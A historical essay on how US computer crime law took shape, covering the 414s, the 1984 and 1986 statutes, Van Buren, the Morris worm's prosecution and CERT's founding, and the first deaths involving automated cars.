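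The best-documented effect of *WarGames* was on policy for protecting computers rather than punishing intruders. Kaplan (2016) describes how President Ronald Reagan watched the film at Camp David the night after it opened, and how it led to the country's first directive on computer security. The House report on the 1984 computer crime bill mentioned the film as a realistic picture of what a personal computer could do, which shows that legislators had it in mind but not that it shaped the bill.

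### The statutes of 1984 and 1986

Later accounts often give the teenagers more credit than this. The full title of *Nervous System*, an article from the consulting firm BRG, says the 414s' hacking "Led to Federal Cyber Law." That seems overstated, because legislators had already been working on a federal law for six years. Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a federal computer crime bill in 1977, and Florida passed its own law the next year. *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act of 1981* (1982) records a hearing on another federal bill, which the House Subcommittee on Civil and Constitutional Rights held more than eight months before *WarGames* opened. By October 1983, 21 states had computer crime laws. The events of 1983 may well have sped up a federal law.

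The executive branch was in no hurry to seek a new computer crime law. Clarke supported two pending bills in principle, but testified that the FBI had not had significant problems prosecuting computer crime under existing laws. In November, a Justice Department official prepared to tell Congress that the department had no position yet and that it might be premature to consider a computer crime law. He asked legislators to deal with credit card fraud separately. The department soon faced a deadline. According to a memo by Roberts (1984), in *Computer Crime Legislation*, Representative William Hughes would take up his own bill on April 26 unless the administration submitted one before then.

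Congress passed the first federal computer crime statute in October 1984 as one chapter of a larger crime act. It was narrow. According to *Prosecuting Computer Crimes*, a Justice Department manual, it made it a felony to obtain classified information and a misdemeanor to read financial records held by banks or to trespass in government computers. The department later testified that the final version had dropped two offenses the House had approved, one of them computer fraud. The statute would not have covered the 414s' entry into a cancer hospital in New York, though it would probably have covered their entry into a government weapons laboratory.

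The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 filled much of this gap by adding offenses for computer fraud, damaging data and trafficking in passwords. A congressional committee report on the legislation cited the 414s' intrusion at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering hospital as proof that computer crime is not only a financial threat. The 414s' most specific influence on the statute seems to be a clause in the new damage offense. The offense usually required a loss of at least $1,000, but under this clause it also applied, regardless of the loss, if an intruder's changes could affect a patient's medical care.

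### A computer as a weapon or as a place

In his testimony, Clarke described computer crime in two ways that pointed toward different laws. He first called the computer an instrument of some traditional crime, "much like a gun, a knife, or a forger's pen." In that description, the crime is the theft or fraud, and the computer is only the tool used to commit it. Later he compared an intruder to someone who walks into an unlocked house and looks through the closets. In that comparison, the computer is a place, and entering it is wrong even if the intruder takes nothing.

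Congress treated the computer as a place that an intruder enters. The House report on the 1984 bill compared the offense to "breaking and entering" and distinguished it from using a computer the way a criminal uses a gun. The central element of the crime became access "without authorization." The 1986 act defined a related phrase, "exceeds authorized access," but left "access" and "authorization" undefined.

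Several alternatives were available:

- **Extend existing crimes.** Virginia did this in 1978, when it redefined computer time as property.
- **Punish fraud or harm.** The Justice Department's 1984 bill made it a felony to access certain computers as part of a scheme to defraud, obtain money by false pretenses or embezzle.
- **Punish only the bypassing of a technical barrier, such as a password.** Clarke reported that intruders' most common defense was that the computer had no security system, so there had been no trespass. He wanted Congress to reject that defense. Twenty years later, Kerr proposed a barrier requirement as the best way to read the statutes.
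- **Study the problem first.** The science subcommittee wanted a commission, and in October 1983 the House had passed a bill to set up a task force on computer crime against small businesses.

Lawmakers could also define the words, but the best-known attempt produced a definition that seemed too broad. Ribicoff's bill defined "access" to include "approach," and many states copied the definition. The Justice Department objected that it seemed to cover standing near a computer.

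The choice of rule makes no difference in a case like Seidlitz's, but it matters a great deal for less serious conduct. The table applies three of the possible rules to two of the cases above and to two situations that Kerr discusses.

| Conduct | Harm or fraud required | Bypassing a barrier required | Any unauthorized access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seidlitz copies valuable software using someone else's initials | Crime | Crime | Crime |
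| Lund runs his dissertation work on other people's accounts | Doubtful | Probably a crime | Crime |
| A tax agency employee looks up acquaintances' returns out of curiosity | No crime | No crime | Crime if permission depends on the user's purpose |
| A student researching the Ku Klux Klan falsely clicks "I agree" on a site open only to white supremacists | No crime | No crime | Crime if the site's terms decide who has permission |

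The trespass rule let prosecutors act against an intruder before any damage occurred, without having to invent a value for what the intruder had seen. Its weakness was that it depended on who gives permission and how, and people agree far less about that for computers than for houses.

### How the offense grew

Courts disagreed almost at once about what counted as access. In Kansas, prosecutors could prove only that a man had repeatedly dialed a telephone company's computer and reached the password prompt. The state's highest court held in 1996 that he had not gained access because he never got past the prompt. It refused to apply the statute's definition, taken from Ribicoff's bill, because a law that broad would be unconstitutionally vague. Washington's highest court had applied nearly the same definition three years earlier to a man who dialed in and guessed at passwords, and found that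 he had gained access. In 2000 a federal court in Iowa went further and held that sending an email accesses every computer it passes through.

Kerr explains the disagreement over what counts as access as a result of two ways of picturing a computer. One treats it as a virtual space, which a user accesses only by getting inside, while the other treats it as a machine that exchanges signals, so any message it processes is access. This problem doesn't arise in the physical world because people know whether they have entered a house.

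The meaning of "authorization" caused more trouble. When Robert Morris appealed his conviction for releasing the worm, the court held in 1991 that the word was too ordinary to need defining for a jury. In 1994 Congress let victims sue under the CFAA, which gave companies a new way to sue competitors and departing employees. In 2000 a federal court in Washington State held in *Shurgard* that employees lose their authorization once they start secretly working for a rival. Other courts suggested that breaking a website's terms could also make access unauthorized.

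These civil rulings also affected criminal cases, because courts generally give a statute's words the same meaning in both. Criminal defendants had few chances to argue for a narrower reading. Kerr counted only about 60 federal convictions for unauthorized access a year, and most defendants pleaded guilty and waived their right to appeal. Lawsuits by employers and website owners therefore did much to determine what the crime covered, although Congress had written the law with hackers in mind.

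Congress meanwhile applied the same wording to far more computers. The 1984 act protected mainly government and bank systems. Amendments in the 1990s extended most of the offenses to any computer used in interstate commerce, which includes practically anything connected to the internet. An amendment in 2001 added many computers abroad. Because the law now covers computers in nearly every office and home, its vague wording can make ordinary behavior criminal, which is less of a risk in a law about classified files.

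Kerr warned in 2003 that the early civil rulings "may prove difficult to change," and for some years he seemed to be right. *Prosecuting Computer Crimes* describes a 2006 appeals court decision, *International Airport Centers v. Citrin*, that adopted the same theory as *Shurgard*. A Florida trial court criticized *Citrin* that year, and several other appeals courts later rejected its approach, so by 2020 the law differed by region.

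### *Van Buren* and the 2022 charging policy

The Supreme Court first interpreted the authorization requirement in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), 35 years after the act passed. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a license plate database in return for about $5,000 from a man who was cooperating with the FBI. He used his own valid login, but department policy allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors argued that Van Buren had exceeded his authorized access because his purpose was improper.

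The Court rejected that argument by six votes to three. The act defines exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to obtain information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain." The majority took "so" to mean by way of a computer the person is allowed to use. Someone therefore breaks this part of the law by entering files or databases that are off limits to them, but not by misusing information they are free to look up. Justice Amy Coney Barrett compared the test to a gate that is either up or down. She said the government's reading would have criminalized a vast amount of everyday computer use, such as checking the news on a work computer. Chief Justice John Roberts, who had reviewed the FBI's testimony as a young White House lawyer in 1983, joined the dissent.

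The decision rejected the theory that a bad motive alone makes access a crime. But it did not adopt Kerr's proposal, because a footnote left open whether only technical barriers can make access unauthorized or whether contracts and policies can too.

In May 2022 the Justice Department changed its charging policy. Prosecutors should now decline to charge *good-faith security research*, which means testing a computer solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. They should also not bring charges merely because someone broke a website's terms of service or an employer's rules on computer use. Seidlitz told his jury that he had copied the software only to prove that the company's security was poor. A prosecutor today would have to consider that claim before charging him, but the 40 rolls of printed source code in his office would count against it.

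The policy is an enforcement choice, so it protects researchers less than a change in the law would. A later administration can withdraw it, and it does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. Congress could have added an exemption for researchers to the act, but its 2020 amendment dealt with voting systems and did not change the authorization wording.

Courts since *Van Buren* have mostly read the CFAA narrowly. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that collecting data from public web pages probably is not access without authorization. In 2025 the Third Circuit rejected a debt collection company's CFAA claim against two employees who had shared a password in breach of company policy, because nobody had hacked anything. Neither ruling settles whether a particular visitor violates the law by continuing after the owner tells them to stay out, a question raised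 in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* and again in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over an AI shopping agent.

### How much of the choice remains

The legal category has lasted much better than courts' early interpretations of it. The law still treats intrusion as a crime of entry, and by 2003 all fifty states and more than forty countries had adopted some version of the offense. The federal act still does not define "access" or "authorization." Courts interpreted authorization broadly around 2000, and it took about two decades and a Supreme Court decision to mostly undo that interpretation.

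It is harder to show that any first case caused this. Two of the conditions for lock-in were met, since real alternatives existed and the trespass wording spread widely. But the wording was in circulation before the 414s, and it has probably survived in part because it works well enough against people who break into computers. The prosecutions in *Lund* and *Gold* mattered mainly because they failed, which convinced legislators that the old law was inadequate.

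Britain's best-known early case involved forgery rather than theft or teenage pranks, yet Parliament created the same offense in 1990. That suggests the details of the first case made little difference to the category, though Parliament could also borrow from American laws. Unlike the American law, the British act defined both "access" and "unauthorised," but the same dispute arose. In 1997 an English court upheld the acquittal of two police officers who had car records looked up on a police computer for private reasons, and two years later the House of Lords rejected part of the court's reasoning. Better drafting in 1986 might have spared American courts some confusion, but much of the difficulty comes from treating a computer as a place that people enter.

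## Punishing one offender and building a response team: the Morris worm

When Robert Morris released his worm on the evening of November 2, 1988, Congress had already made it a crime to enter a computer without authorization. But nobody had applied that law to a program that spread by itself, and no organization had the job of stopping one. Christopher Kelty, in *The Morris Worm*, distinguishes two responses. The Justice Department prosecuted Morris, and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set up a team to handle computer emergencies. Because both responses began with the same event, the harm itself can't explain differences in their outcomes.

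### How the worm spread

The Second Circuit's opinion in his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), says that Morris, then a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wanted to show that security on computer networks was inadequate. A friend of his, however, told *The New York Times* that the worm was a harmless experiment that had spread because of a programming error, according to the FBI's *Morris Worm*. Morris declined to speak to the commission that Cornell appointed to investigate, and its members thought he might have had no clear purpose.

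The worm had four ways into a computer. Two used flaws in common programs on machines running versions of the Unix operating system. Sendmail, which delivered email, had a debugging option that let a distant user send it commands instead of a message. Fingerd, which answered requests for information about a computer's users, did not check the length of a request, so an overlong one could overwrite part of the computer's memory and make it run the sender's code. The worm also guessed passwords, using lists that included the computer's own dictionary. Spafford reports in *The Internet Worm Incident* that some sites found it had guessed more than half of their passwords. Finally, the worm used "trusted host" arrangements, which let a user on one computer enter another without a password.

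Morris did not want the worm to slow computers down, since that would draw attention to it. He therefore programmed it to check whether a computer already had a copy and, if so, not to install another. But he worried that a system manager could keep the worm out by making a clean computer falsely report that it had a copy, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that response.

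One in seven was far too often. Suppose the worm has reached every vulnerable computer and each copy contacts c of them an hour. One contact in seven adds a copy, so the number of copies doubles every 7 × ln 2 / c hours, or about 4.9 / c. If each copy makes ten contacts an hour, the number doubles about every half hour, and after five hours a computer that started with one copy would have more than a thousand. Real computers stalled long before that. Morris expected each shutdown to clear out a computer's copies, and people typically shut computers down every week or two. With a ratio of one in 7,000, the same ten contacts an hour would have doubled the copies only about every twenty days, and his plan might have worked.

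Morris released the worm from a computer at MIT to hide its origin, and soon saw that it was spreading much faster than he had expected. He and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Researchers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere took the program apart and circulated fixes. The worm destroyed no files, and most sites had removed it within about two days.

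Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The General Accounting Office (GAO), in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), traced the usual figure of 6,000 to press accounts. Someone at MIT had estimated that the worm infected 10% of the university's machines, and someone else apparently applied that percentage to the roughly 60,000 computers on the internet. This was unreasonable because other sites didn't have the same share of vulnerable machines as MIT. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network thought that 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate. He put the total loss between $100,000 and $10 million. According to Geymont (1989), in *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible*, the Cornell commission called a $96 million estimate grossly exaggerated and self-serving.

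The uncertainty did not affect Morris's guilt, because the law required a loss of only $1,000 and individual sites had lost far more. It may have influenced how seriously officials and the public took the event.

### Whether to charge Morris with a felony

It was unclear whether Morris had committed a serious crime. Early in the investigation, a Justice Department attorney said that any steps Morris had taken to stop the worm would make criminal intent harder to prove (Ostrow and Maugh, *Legal Doubts Rise in Computer Virus Case*). GAO doubted that the CFAA covered every incident of this kind. A program that arrives by email enters by a nominally authorized route, and one that only slows a computer may not "prevent authorized use" of it, as the statute required. The other available laws looked less suitable. Wire fraud normally involves an attempt to obtain something of value, and Congress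 had aimed a law on counterfeit access devices at credit card abuse.

Prosecutors also disagreed about how severely to treat him. Frederick Scullin, the US attorney in Syracuse, gave Morris limited immunity and asked the Justice Department to let him plead guilty to a misdemeanor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). *Split Seen on How to Prosecute Man Accused of ARPANET Virus*, a news digest from February 1989, reports that Scullin wanted the information Morris could provide, while some officials in Washington were angry about the immunity and wanted a felony charge to deter others.

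Cornell's commission published its findings that April. It concluded that Morris had acted alone and with "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences, Meredith (1989) reported in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*. It rejected the defense that he had done the public a service by exposing weak security, pointing out that society does not excuse burglary because it makes people more careful. But it also called the worm a juvenile act that was out of character for Morris. Although it had not polled computer scientists, it had the impression that many of them wanted a punishment that would not ruin his career.

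The officials who wanted a felony charge prevailed. In July 1989 a grand jury indicted Morris on a single count, which carried up to five years in prison. *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network* (Markoff, 1989) reports that the indictment was the first under one provision of the 1986 act. The Justice Department called Morris the first person charged under the act, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cornell Student Indicted Over Mass Computer Virus* (1989), but Herbert Zinn had already been sentenced under it. Morris's lawyer asked for a dismissal, arguing among other things that prosecutors had broken an agreement by telling reporters about a possible misdemeanor plea. A magistrate refused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Whiz Still Faces Felony Charge*.

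After the jury convicted Morris, the judge sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine, plus the costs of his supervision. Unlike Zinn, he did not go to prison. The sentence was close to what a misdemeanor plea might have brought, but the conviction left Morris with a felony record. Eugene Spafford, the Purdue computer scientist who wrote one of the main analyses of the worm, later said in Computerwoche's *Where is Robert Morris now* that a misdemeanor might have been better and that Morris should be considered for a pardon.

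### How the court read "intentionally"

Morris's appeal depended partly on *mens rea*, the state of mind that a crime requires. The provision applied to anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and by doing so damages information or prevents authorized use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Federal interest computers included those that the government and banks used. Morris had meant his worm to enter other people's computers, but he had not meant to disable them. If "intentionally" applied to the damage as well as the access, prosecutors had not proved their case.

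The government's simplest argument was that "intentionally" applied only to access, because a comma separated the words about access from the words about damage. The Second Circuit did not think a comma could settle the matter. Courts had sometimes relied on punctuation, but in other statutes they had applied a word like "intentionally" to later phrases regardless of punctuation. The judges therefore turned to the provision's history.

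The most important evidence was the 1984 act, which had used the word "knowingly" twice, once before the access clause and again before the damage clause. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" and put it only before the access clause. The judges inferred that Congress had dropped the second requirement on purpose.

They also considered why Congress had changed the word. A Senate report explained that "knowingly" might cover someone who stumbled into another person's files, and that the stricter word would protect such people. That concern was about how someone got into a computer, not what happened afterwards.

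Morris had good replies. The same Senate report said the new provision was meant for people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" other people's data. The House committee called it a "malicious damage" felony, and so did Representative William Hughes in the floor debate. The government pointed out that other parts of the act stated a mental requirement twice, which suggested that Congress knew how to repeat the requirement when it wanted to. Morris answered that those parts had to name two mental states because they used two different ones, but a single state that applied throughout needed only one mention.

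The court called that explanation plausible, but it did not fit the 1984 version, which had repeated the *same* word. The court dismissed the statements from Congress as "isolated language" and upheld the conviction.

The comparison with the earlier version is a reasonable basis for the ruling, but the evidence was more evenly balanced than the result suggests. Three statements from the legislators responsible for the provision described a crime of deliberate damage, and a drafter might drop a repeated word to shorten the sentence. Under the ruling, anyone who deliberately entered a computer without permission was guilty of a felony if the entry happened to cause $1,000 of loss, even through a programming mistake. Morris therefore could not use the one-in-seven rule as a defense, although it was the main reason the worm did so much harm.

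### How the court found access "without authorization"

Morris also argued that he had not acted without authorization. He had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, and anyone with an account on the internet could send email to other computers and ask about their users. At most, he said, he had exceeded his authorized access, which this provision did not punish. A Senate report supported his argument, saying that Congress had aimed the provision at "outsiders" with no authority to use any federal interest computer.

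The court answered that a person can be an insider on one computer and an outsider on another. The Senate report gave the example of a Labor Department employee who uses the department's computers to break into one at the FBI. A provision aimed mainly at complete outsiders could still cover such a person, and it would be strange if an account at one university protected someone who broke into military computers.

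The harder question was whether sending email to a computer could be access without authorization when everyone was free to send it. The judges found that Morris had not used sendmail, which sends mail, or fingerd, which looks up users, "in any way related to their intended function." He had found holes in both programs that gave him a special way into other computers.

This test suits fingerd well, because nobody intended a request for a user's name to overwrite the computer's memory, but it suits sendmail less well. The National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988) describes the debugging option as a documented feature for use during program development. Programmers had therefore intended sendmail to accept commands, though not from Morris or for this purpose. The test's result depends on whose intention counts and how narrowly a court describes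 it, and the statute does not mention intended functions. The judges conceded that other uses of these programs might fall in a "nebulous area."

The conviction did not depend on the intended-function test, which was one of several grounds. The worm had also guessed passwords to enter computers where Morris had no account, which would count as bypassing a barrier under almost any rule. Morris had weakened his position by conceding that he could have been guilty of a misdemeanor under another part of the act, since that offense also required access without authorization. The court offered little explanation of the test, but it is the part of the opinion most obviously useful in later disputes about software that does something its makers did not expect.

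### How Congress revised the offense

Legislators were trying to change the law before the appeals court ruled. *It's Virus Season Again, Has Your Computer Been Vaccinated?*, a 1994 law review note, lists two House bills on computer viruses from 1989, neither of which became law, and a set of Senate amendments first offered in 1990. At a Senate hearing in May 1989, the astronomer Clifford Stoll described how the worm stopped his research. The worm therefore seems to have brought the subject to Congress's attention independently of the court's opinion.

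Whereas Morris argued for a narrower reading of the law, the note argues that the law was already too narrow, because a crime of unauthorized *access* would miss most people who write harmful programs. The typical virus author in those years put the virus in a file and let other people carry it from computer to computer on diskettes. The author never personally entered most of the computers that the virus damaged, and the people who spread it had permission to use those computers.

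Congress dealt with both problems in September 1994. The amended provision covered anyone who knowingly transmitted a harmful program or command, so prosecutors no longer had to show that the sender had accessed each computer. It made the offense a felony if the sender intended to cause damage and a misdemeanor if the sender acted with reckless disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

Two years later Congress revised the offense again. It kept a felony for anyone, potentially including employees as well as intruders, who transmits a program and intentionally causes damage. It added a felony for people who intentionally access a computer without authorization and recklessly cause damage, and a misdemeanor for those whose unauthorized access causes any other damage. The table shows how each version would treat an intruder whose program causes enough loss to qualify.

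| Intruder's attitude to the damage | 1986 act, as the Second Circuit read it | 1994 amendment | 1996 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended it | Felony | Felony | Felony |
| Recklessly ignored the risk | Felony | Misdemeanor | Felony |
| Neither intended it nor was reckless | Felony | Not covered by the damage offense | Misdemeanor |

If the Cornell commission was right that Morris was reckless, the 1994 version of the law would have made his offense the misdemeanor that Scullin had proposed, and the 1996 version would have made it a felony again. If a jury had found only an honest miscalculation, he would have committed no damage offense under the 1994 version and a misdemeanor under the 1996 version.

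The Second Circuit's interpretation of the damage provision governed for only about three and a half years. Congress left the royalty ban in *Kimble* alone, but here legislators were paying attention, partly because new viruses kept the subject in the news. They did not return to the crime of "malicious damage" that their predecessors had described in 1986. Since 1996, intruders have again been criminally responsible for unintended damage, as they were under the court's interpretation, though with a lighter penalty. The act still has the three levels.

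It is hard to say whether the felony conviction deterred anyone, because there is no way to know how many more viruses would have appeared without it. The 1994 note says that the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case sent a message of deterrence to would-be virus writers, but it also reports about 100 new viruses or variants a month. Many came from Bulgaria and the former Soviet Union, where an American conviction can't have mattered much.

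### The creation of CERT

While prosecutors considered charges, other officials asked why the response had been so disorganized. People who noticed the worm had not known whom to tell. Many sites protected themselves by disconnecting from the network, which also cut them off from the repairs Berkeley was distributing over it. Researchers at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, received conflicting repairs and had no Unix expert to say which to trust.

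On November 8, six days after the worm appeared, the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators. They agreed unanimously on eleven recommendations. The main ones were a coordination center reachable at any hour, a response team able to analyze a hostile program, and an emergency telephone network that would still work if the internet did not. They also wanted a way to check that a repair came from its claimed author, since an attacker could disguise a harmful program as one.

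The National Computer Security Center acknowledged that an "old boy network" of computer scientists, not the government, had defeated the worm. It recommended staying on good terms with these scientists and wanted legal protection for anyone whose hastily written repair made things worse. None of its eleven recommendations would have required software vendors to fix flaws or fix them sooner.

DARPA moved faster than the committees. On November 14, its deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, and the two agreed to start a response team there, according to Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988*. The team became the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT). William Scherlis, one of two DARPA researchers who had spent three days fielding calls about the worm,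 had already recommended a similar team under the name National Computer Infection Action Team.

CERT began with an informal agreement and few staff. Slayton and Clarke (2020), in *Trusting Infrastructure*, describe a charter based on "a handshake agreement" between DARPA and the institute. The Defense Department announced the team on December 6, and the first emergency call came that night from a federal laboratory with an intruder in its computers. By the end of the first week, the director, Richard Pethia, had found four people to work on it part-time. Some early staff had no experience in computer security. One of them, Pethia's administrative assistant Georgia Killcrece, saw a colleague answering calls and passing them to experts and decided she could do that too. She later became a leader in helping other teams get started.

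The Defense Department's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) called for a larger, national center under the National Computer Security Center and the government's standards institute, and treated DARPA's project as a prototype for it. In June 1989 GAO found that CERT had no authority to enforce its recommendations. GAO wanted the president's science advisor to set up an interagency group that would make security policy for the whole internet.

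Others copied the prototype. The Energy Department, NASA and the military soon had teams of their own, and Japan and South Korea later modeled national teams on CERT. This looks like the increasing returns that Hathaway describes in courts, since each new team made the format more familiar and gave the next one somebody to ask for help. The format was also easy to copy because a team with no power over anyone threatened nobody, whereas a central authority would have had to overrule the universities and agencies that ran their own computers.

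Later incidents also helped response teams spread. Denmark's academic network formed one in 1991 after two hackers there tried to enter NASA computers. Australian universities formed one after intruders used their machines in 1992 to attack American and European government sites, which endangered the network connection NASA was subsidizing. Both had help from CERT. Each seems to have needed its own incident before acting, but by then it had a model to follow.

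### Fifteen years of building trust

A response team needs people to share information with it, but attackers could use a report of an unrepaired flaw. The researchers who stopped the worm mostly knew one another, but still sometimes wondered whether a repair was really another virus or whether a caller was really from MIT. CERT's staff mostly came from outside that circle, so they had to persuade people to trust CERT without knowing them personally.

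A year after Morris's worm, another worm spread through computers on a different network. Teams at several sites analyzed it separately, and small errors in their analyses kept them from realizing that they were all looking at the same program. In 1990 CERT and ten other teams formed a group to coordinate their work, and in 1992 it became the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). To join, a team needed a nomination from an existing member and the approval of two-thirds of the steering committee. Nine of the original eleven teams belonged to the US government.

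This worked while the group was small. By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, 39% of them commercial. The older members worried that these companies would not share what they knew, because they competed with one another and had promised their customers confidentiality.

The teams tried written standards next. In 1998 a working group published RFC 2350, which set out what a response team should tell the public about whom it served, which incidents it handled and how to reach it securely. But Slayton and Clarke point out that agreeing on how a team should behave is easier than being confident that a particular team will behave that way. Coordination was still slow when the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999. FIRST needed almost four days to collect reports from its members and assemble a global picture, and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, a founder of Germany's academic team, recalled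 that most of the map was blank.

The more successful efforts after that were regional. European teams had already let a central coordination service close in 1999 because some found it too "top-down" and they could not agree on what it should do. In 2000 they started Trusted Introducer, which checked whether a team followed good practice before vouching for it. It had accredited eight teams by the end of 2001 and 48 by 2006. Asian and Pacific teams founded their own group in 2003 and soon began holding joint drills. Chinese, Japanese and Korean teams took part despite tensions among their governments. When European trainers ran courses for new staff, participants asked for more time to get to know one another, so the organizers added a social event on Friday night.

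Slayton and Clarke end their history in 2005, about fifteen years after the first workshops, when the main arrangements had mostly settled. Even then trust was limited, and people in FIRST joked that they trusted a team only as far as they could throw its members. An attempt to automate the exchange of incident reports produced a format with so many options that partners had to negotiate separate agreements before using it. The history relies heavily on interviews with the people who built these arrangements, who may overstate the importance of personal friendship. But membership numbers and meeting records also show how slowly the network grew outside the United States and Europe. FIRST had no South American members until 2002 and no African ones until 2010.

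### Who should hear about a flaw first

Before the worm, computer scientists had no agreed practice for reporting security flaws. The Cornell commission found that some favored reporting them, while others feared that doing so would only tell attackers where to look. The commission condemned Morris's use of the flaws he had found, but thought he could hardly be blamed for not reporting them, since his colleagues and teachers had given him no clear guidance.

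Keeping a flaw secret leaves every user exposed if an attacker finds it, but publishing a repair also reveals the flaw to attackers. GAO described a case from the weeks after the worm that involved a hole in a file transfer program. Berkeley had issued a repair in October 1988, but other vendors had not. In November and December, intruders used the hole to enter several sites. One was Mitre, a research organization that had repaired many of its computers but not the one the intruders found. Another was Lawrence Livermore, a weapons laboratory that had repaired its machines running Berkeley software but was still waiting for the other vendor's repair.

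CERT gradually became the go-between. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) reported that the team had taken on telling vendors about weaknesses revealed by attacks. The usual practice was to warn the vendor privately and say nothing in public until a repair was ready. This protected users only if the vendor fixed the flaw quickly. In 1993, people who thought vendors were using the secrecy to delay repairs started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where anyone could post the details of a flaw.

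A compromise eventually became common practice. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor first, but sets a date for publishing it whether or not the vendor has fixed it. This gives the vendor time to fix the flaw and a reason to do so before the deadline. CERT adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, chose 90 days in 2014.

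Kelty notes that academic computer scientists now routinely demonstrate flaws in public to force vendors to fix them, though usually by publishing a paper rather than releasing a working program. From that point of view, Morris looks like an incompetent practitioner of a respectable profession. He later worked in that profession as a researcher at MIT.

The worm was only one source of this practice. CERT, which would not have existed in that form without the worm, gave people somewhere to send reports. The deadlines came from a later argument about vendors' delays, in which people also complained about CERT's early secrecy.

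### What each response made normal

The prosecution made it normal to treat a damaging experiment on other people's computers as a crime, even when a student who meant no harm ran it. It also led lawyers and legislators to focus mainly on the offender's state of mind. Congress changed the rules on state of mind twice in the 1990s, but both times it was still deciding how guilty the sender of a program was.

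CERT made it normal to report an incident to people whose job was to help, and to share a repair with strangers. By its twenty-fifth anniversary there were 316 response teams in 69 countries, according to Claims Journal. The law against intrusion could take effect nationwide in a single day, but these habits took many years to spread and depended on people choosing to adopt them. A response team wants the author of a runaway program to call at once and explain how it works, but a person facing a felony charge has good reason to say nothing, as Morris did when the Cornell commission asked to interview him. Scullin's offer of a misdemeanor in return for information was an attempt to get some punishment and some cooperation.

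Neither response put much responsibility on the companies that sold the software, and some people objected to this at the time. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a Foundation for American Innovation commentary comparing the worm with a recent incident involving AI agents, mentions a *Washington Post* reader who found it ironic that vendors blamed Morris for holes they had shipped themselves. The technical evidence supports the complaint. According to Spafford, many vendors and site administrators had left sendmail's debugging option switched on. More than a month after the worm, several vendors had reportedly still not supplied fixes for the two flaws it used.

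The vendors had some excuses. One company told GAO that a single repair could require about twelve versions for its different computers, that each version needed testing in case it opened a new hole, and that sending them to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars. Site managers shared the blame, because many allowed weak passwords or failed to install repairs they already had. Part of the problem was economic. Slayton and Clarke observe that buyers cannot easily tell whether a system is secure, so its maker has little reason to spend heavily on security.

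The general law explains why vendors escaped liability better than the prosecution of Morris does. The worm wasted people's time but broke nothing, and the economic loss rule usually bars tort suits over such losses. Victims would have had to rely on their contracts, which the vendors had written, whatever was decided about Morris. The prosecution may still have helped vendors, since people who blame an intruder are less likely to blame a defective product. Kelty makes a related point about security researchers, who were preoccupied with attackers and rarely thought of failures as accidents that complex systems produce in ordinary use.

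In 2001 Congress made part of this protection explicit by adding a sentence to the CFAA that bars lawsuits under the act over the negligent design of computer hardware or software.

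## Deciding who is to blame: the first deaths involving automated cars

Carmakers lack the legal protection that software vendors had after the Morris worm, because people can sue over deaths and injuries. When cars began to steer themselves, regulators, prosecutors and juries had to divide the blame for a crash between the company that built the system and the person who was supposed to watch it.

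### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a scale of automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Levels 0 to 2 are *driver assistance*. A Level 2 car can steer and control its own speed, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Levels 3 to 5 are *automated driving*, in which the system does all the driving, sometimes only on certain roads or in good weather. A Level 3 car may still ask the driver to take over.

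Tesla's Autopilot was a Level 2 system, despite its name. Uber was aiming for Level 4 on routes it had mapped. Its system was unfinished, so the company paid an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The operator had much the same task as a driver using Autopilot, even though Uber was building a car that would not need a driver.

Regulators had not planned for this arrangement. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal safety standards for vehicles, while the states regulate drivers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. Its report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), pointed out that the division between federal and state regulation suits test cars poorly, because it may be unclear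 whether the computer or the human is in control.

### Joshua Brown and the question of a defect

On May 7, 2016, Joshua Brown was driving a Tesla Model S along a Florida highway with Autopilot on when a truck turned left across his path. Neither Brown nor the car braked. The car hit the trailer at 74 miles per hour and went underneath it, tearing off the roof and killing Brown. People usually treat Brown's death as the first involving Autopilot, although a driver in China had died in a Tesla that January.

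NHTSA investigated whether the car had a defect, which could have led to a recall. According to the agency's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2017), none of the dozen manufacturers it surveyed had designed automatic emergency braking to handle traffic crossing the car's path. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a crossing target, so Tesla's braking was no worse than the rest of the industry's. NHTSA also calculated that Brown should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. It closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect.

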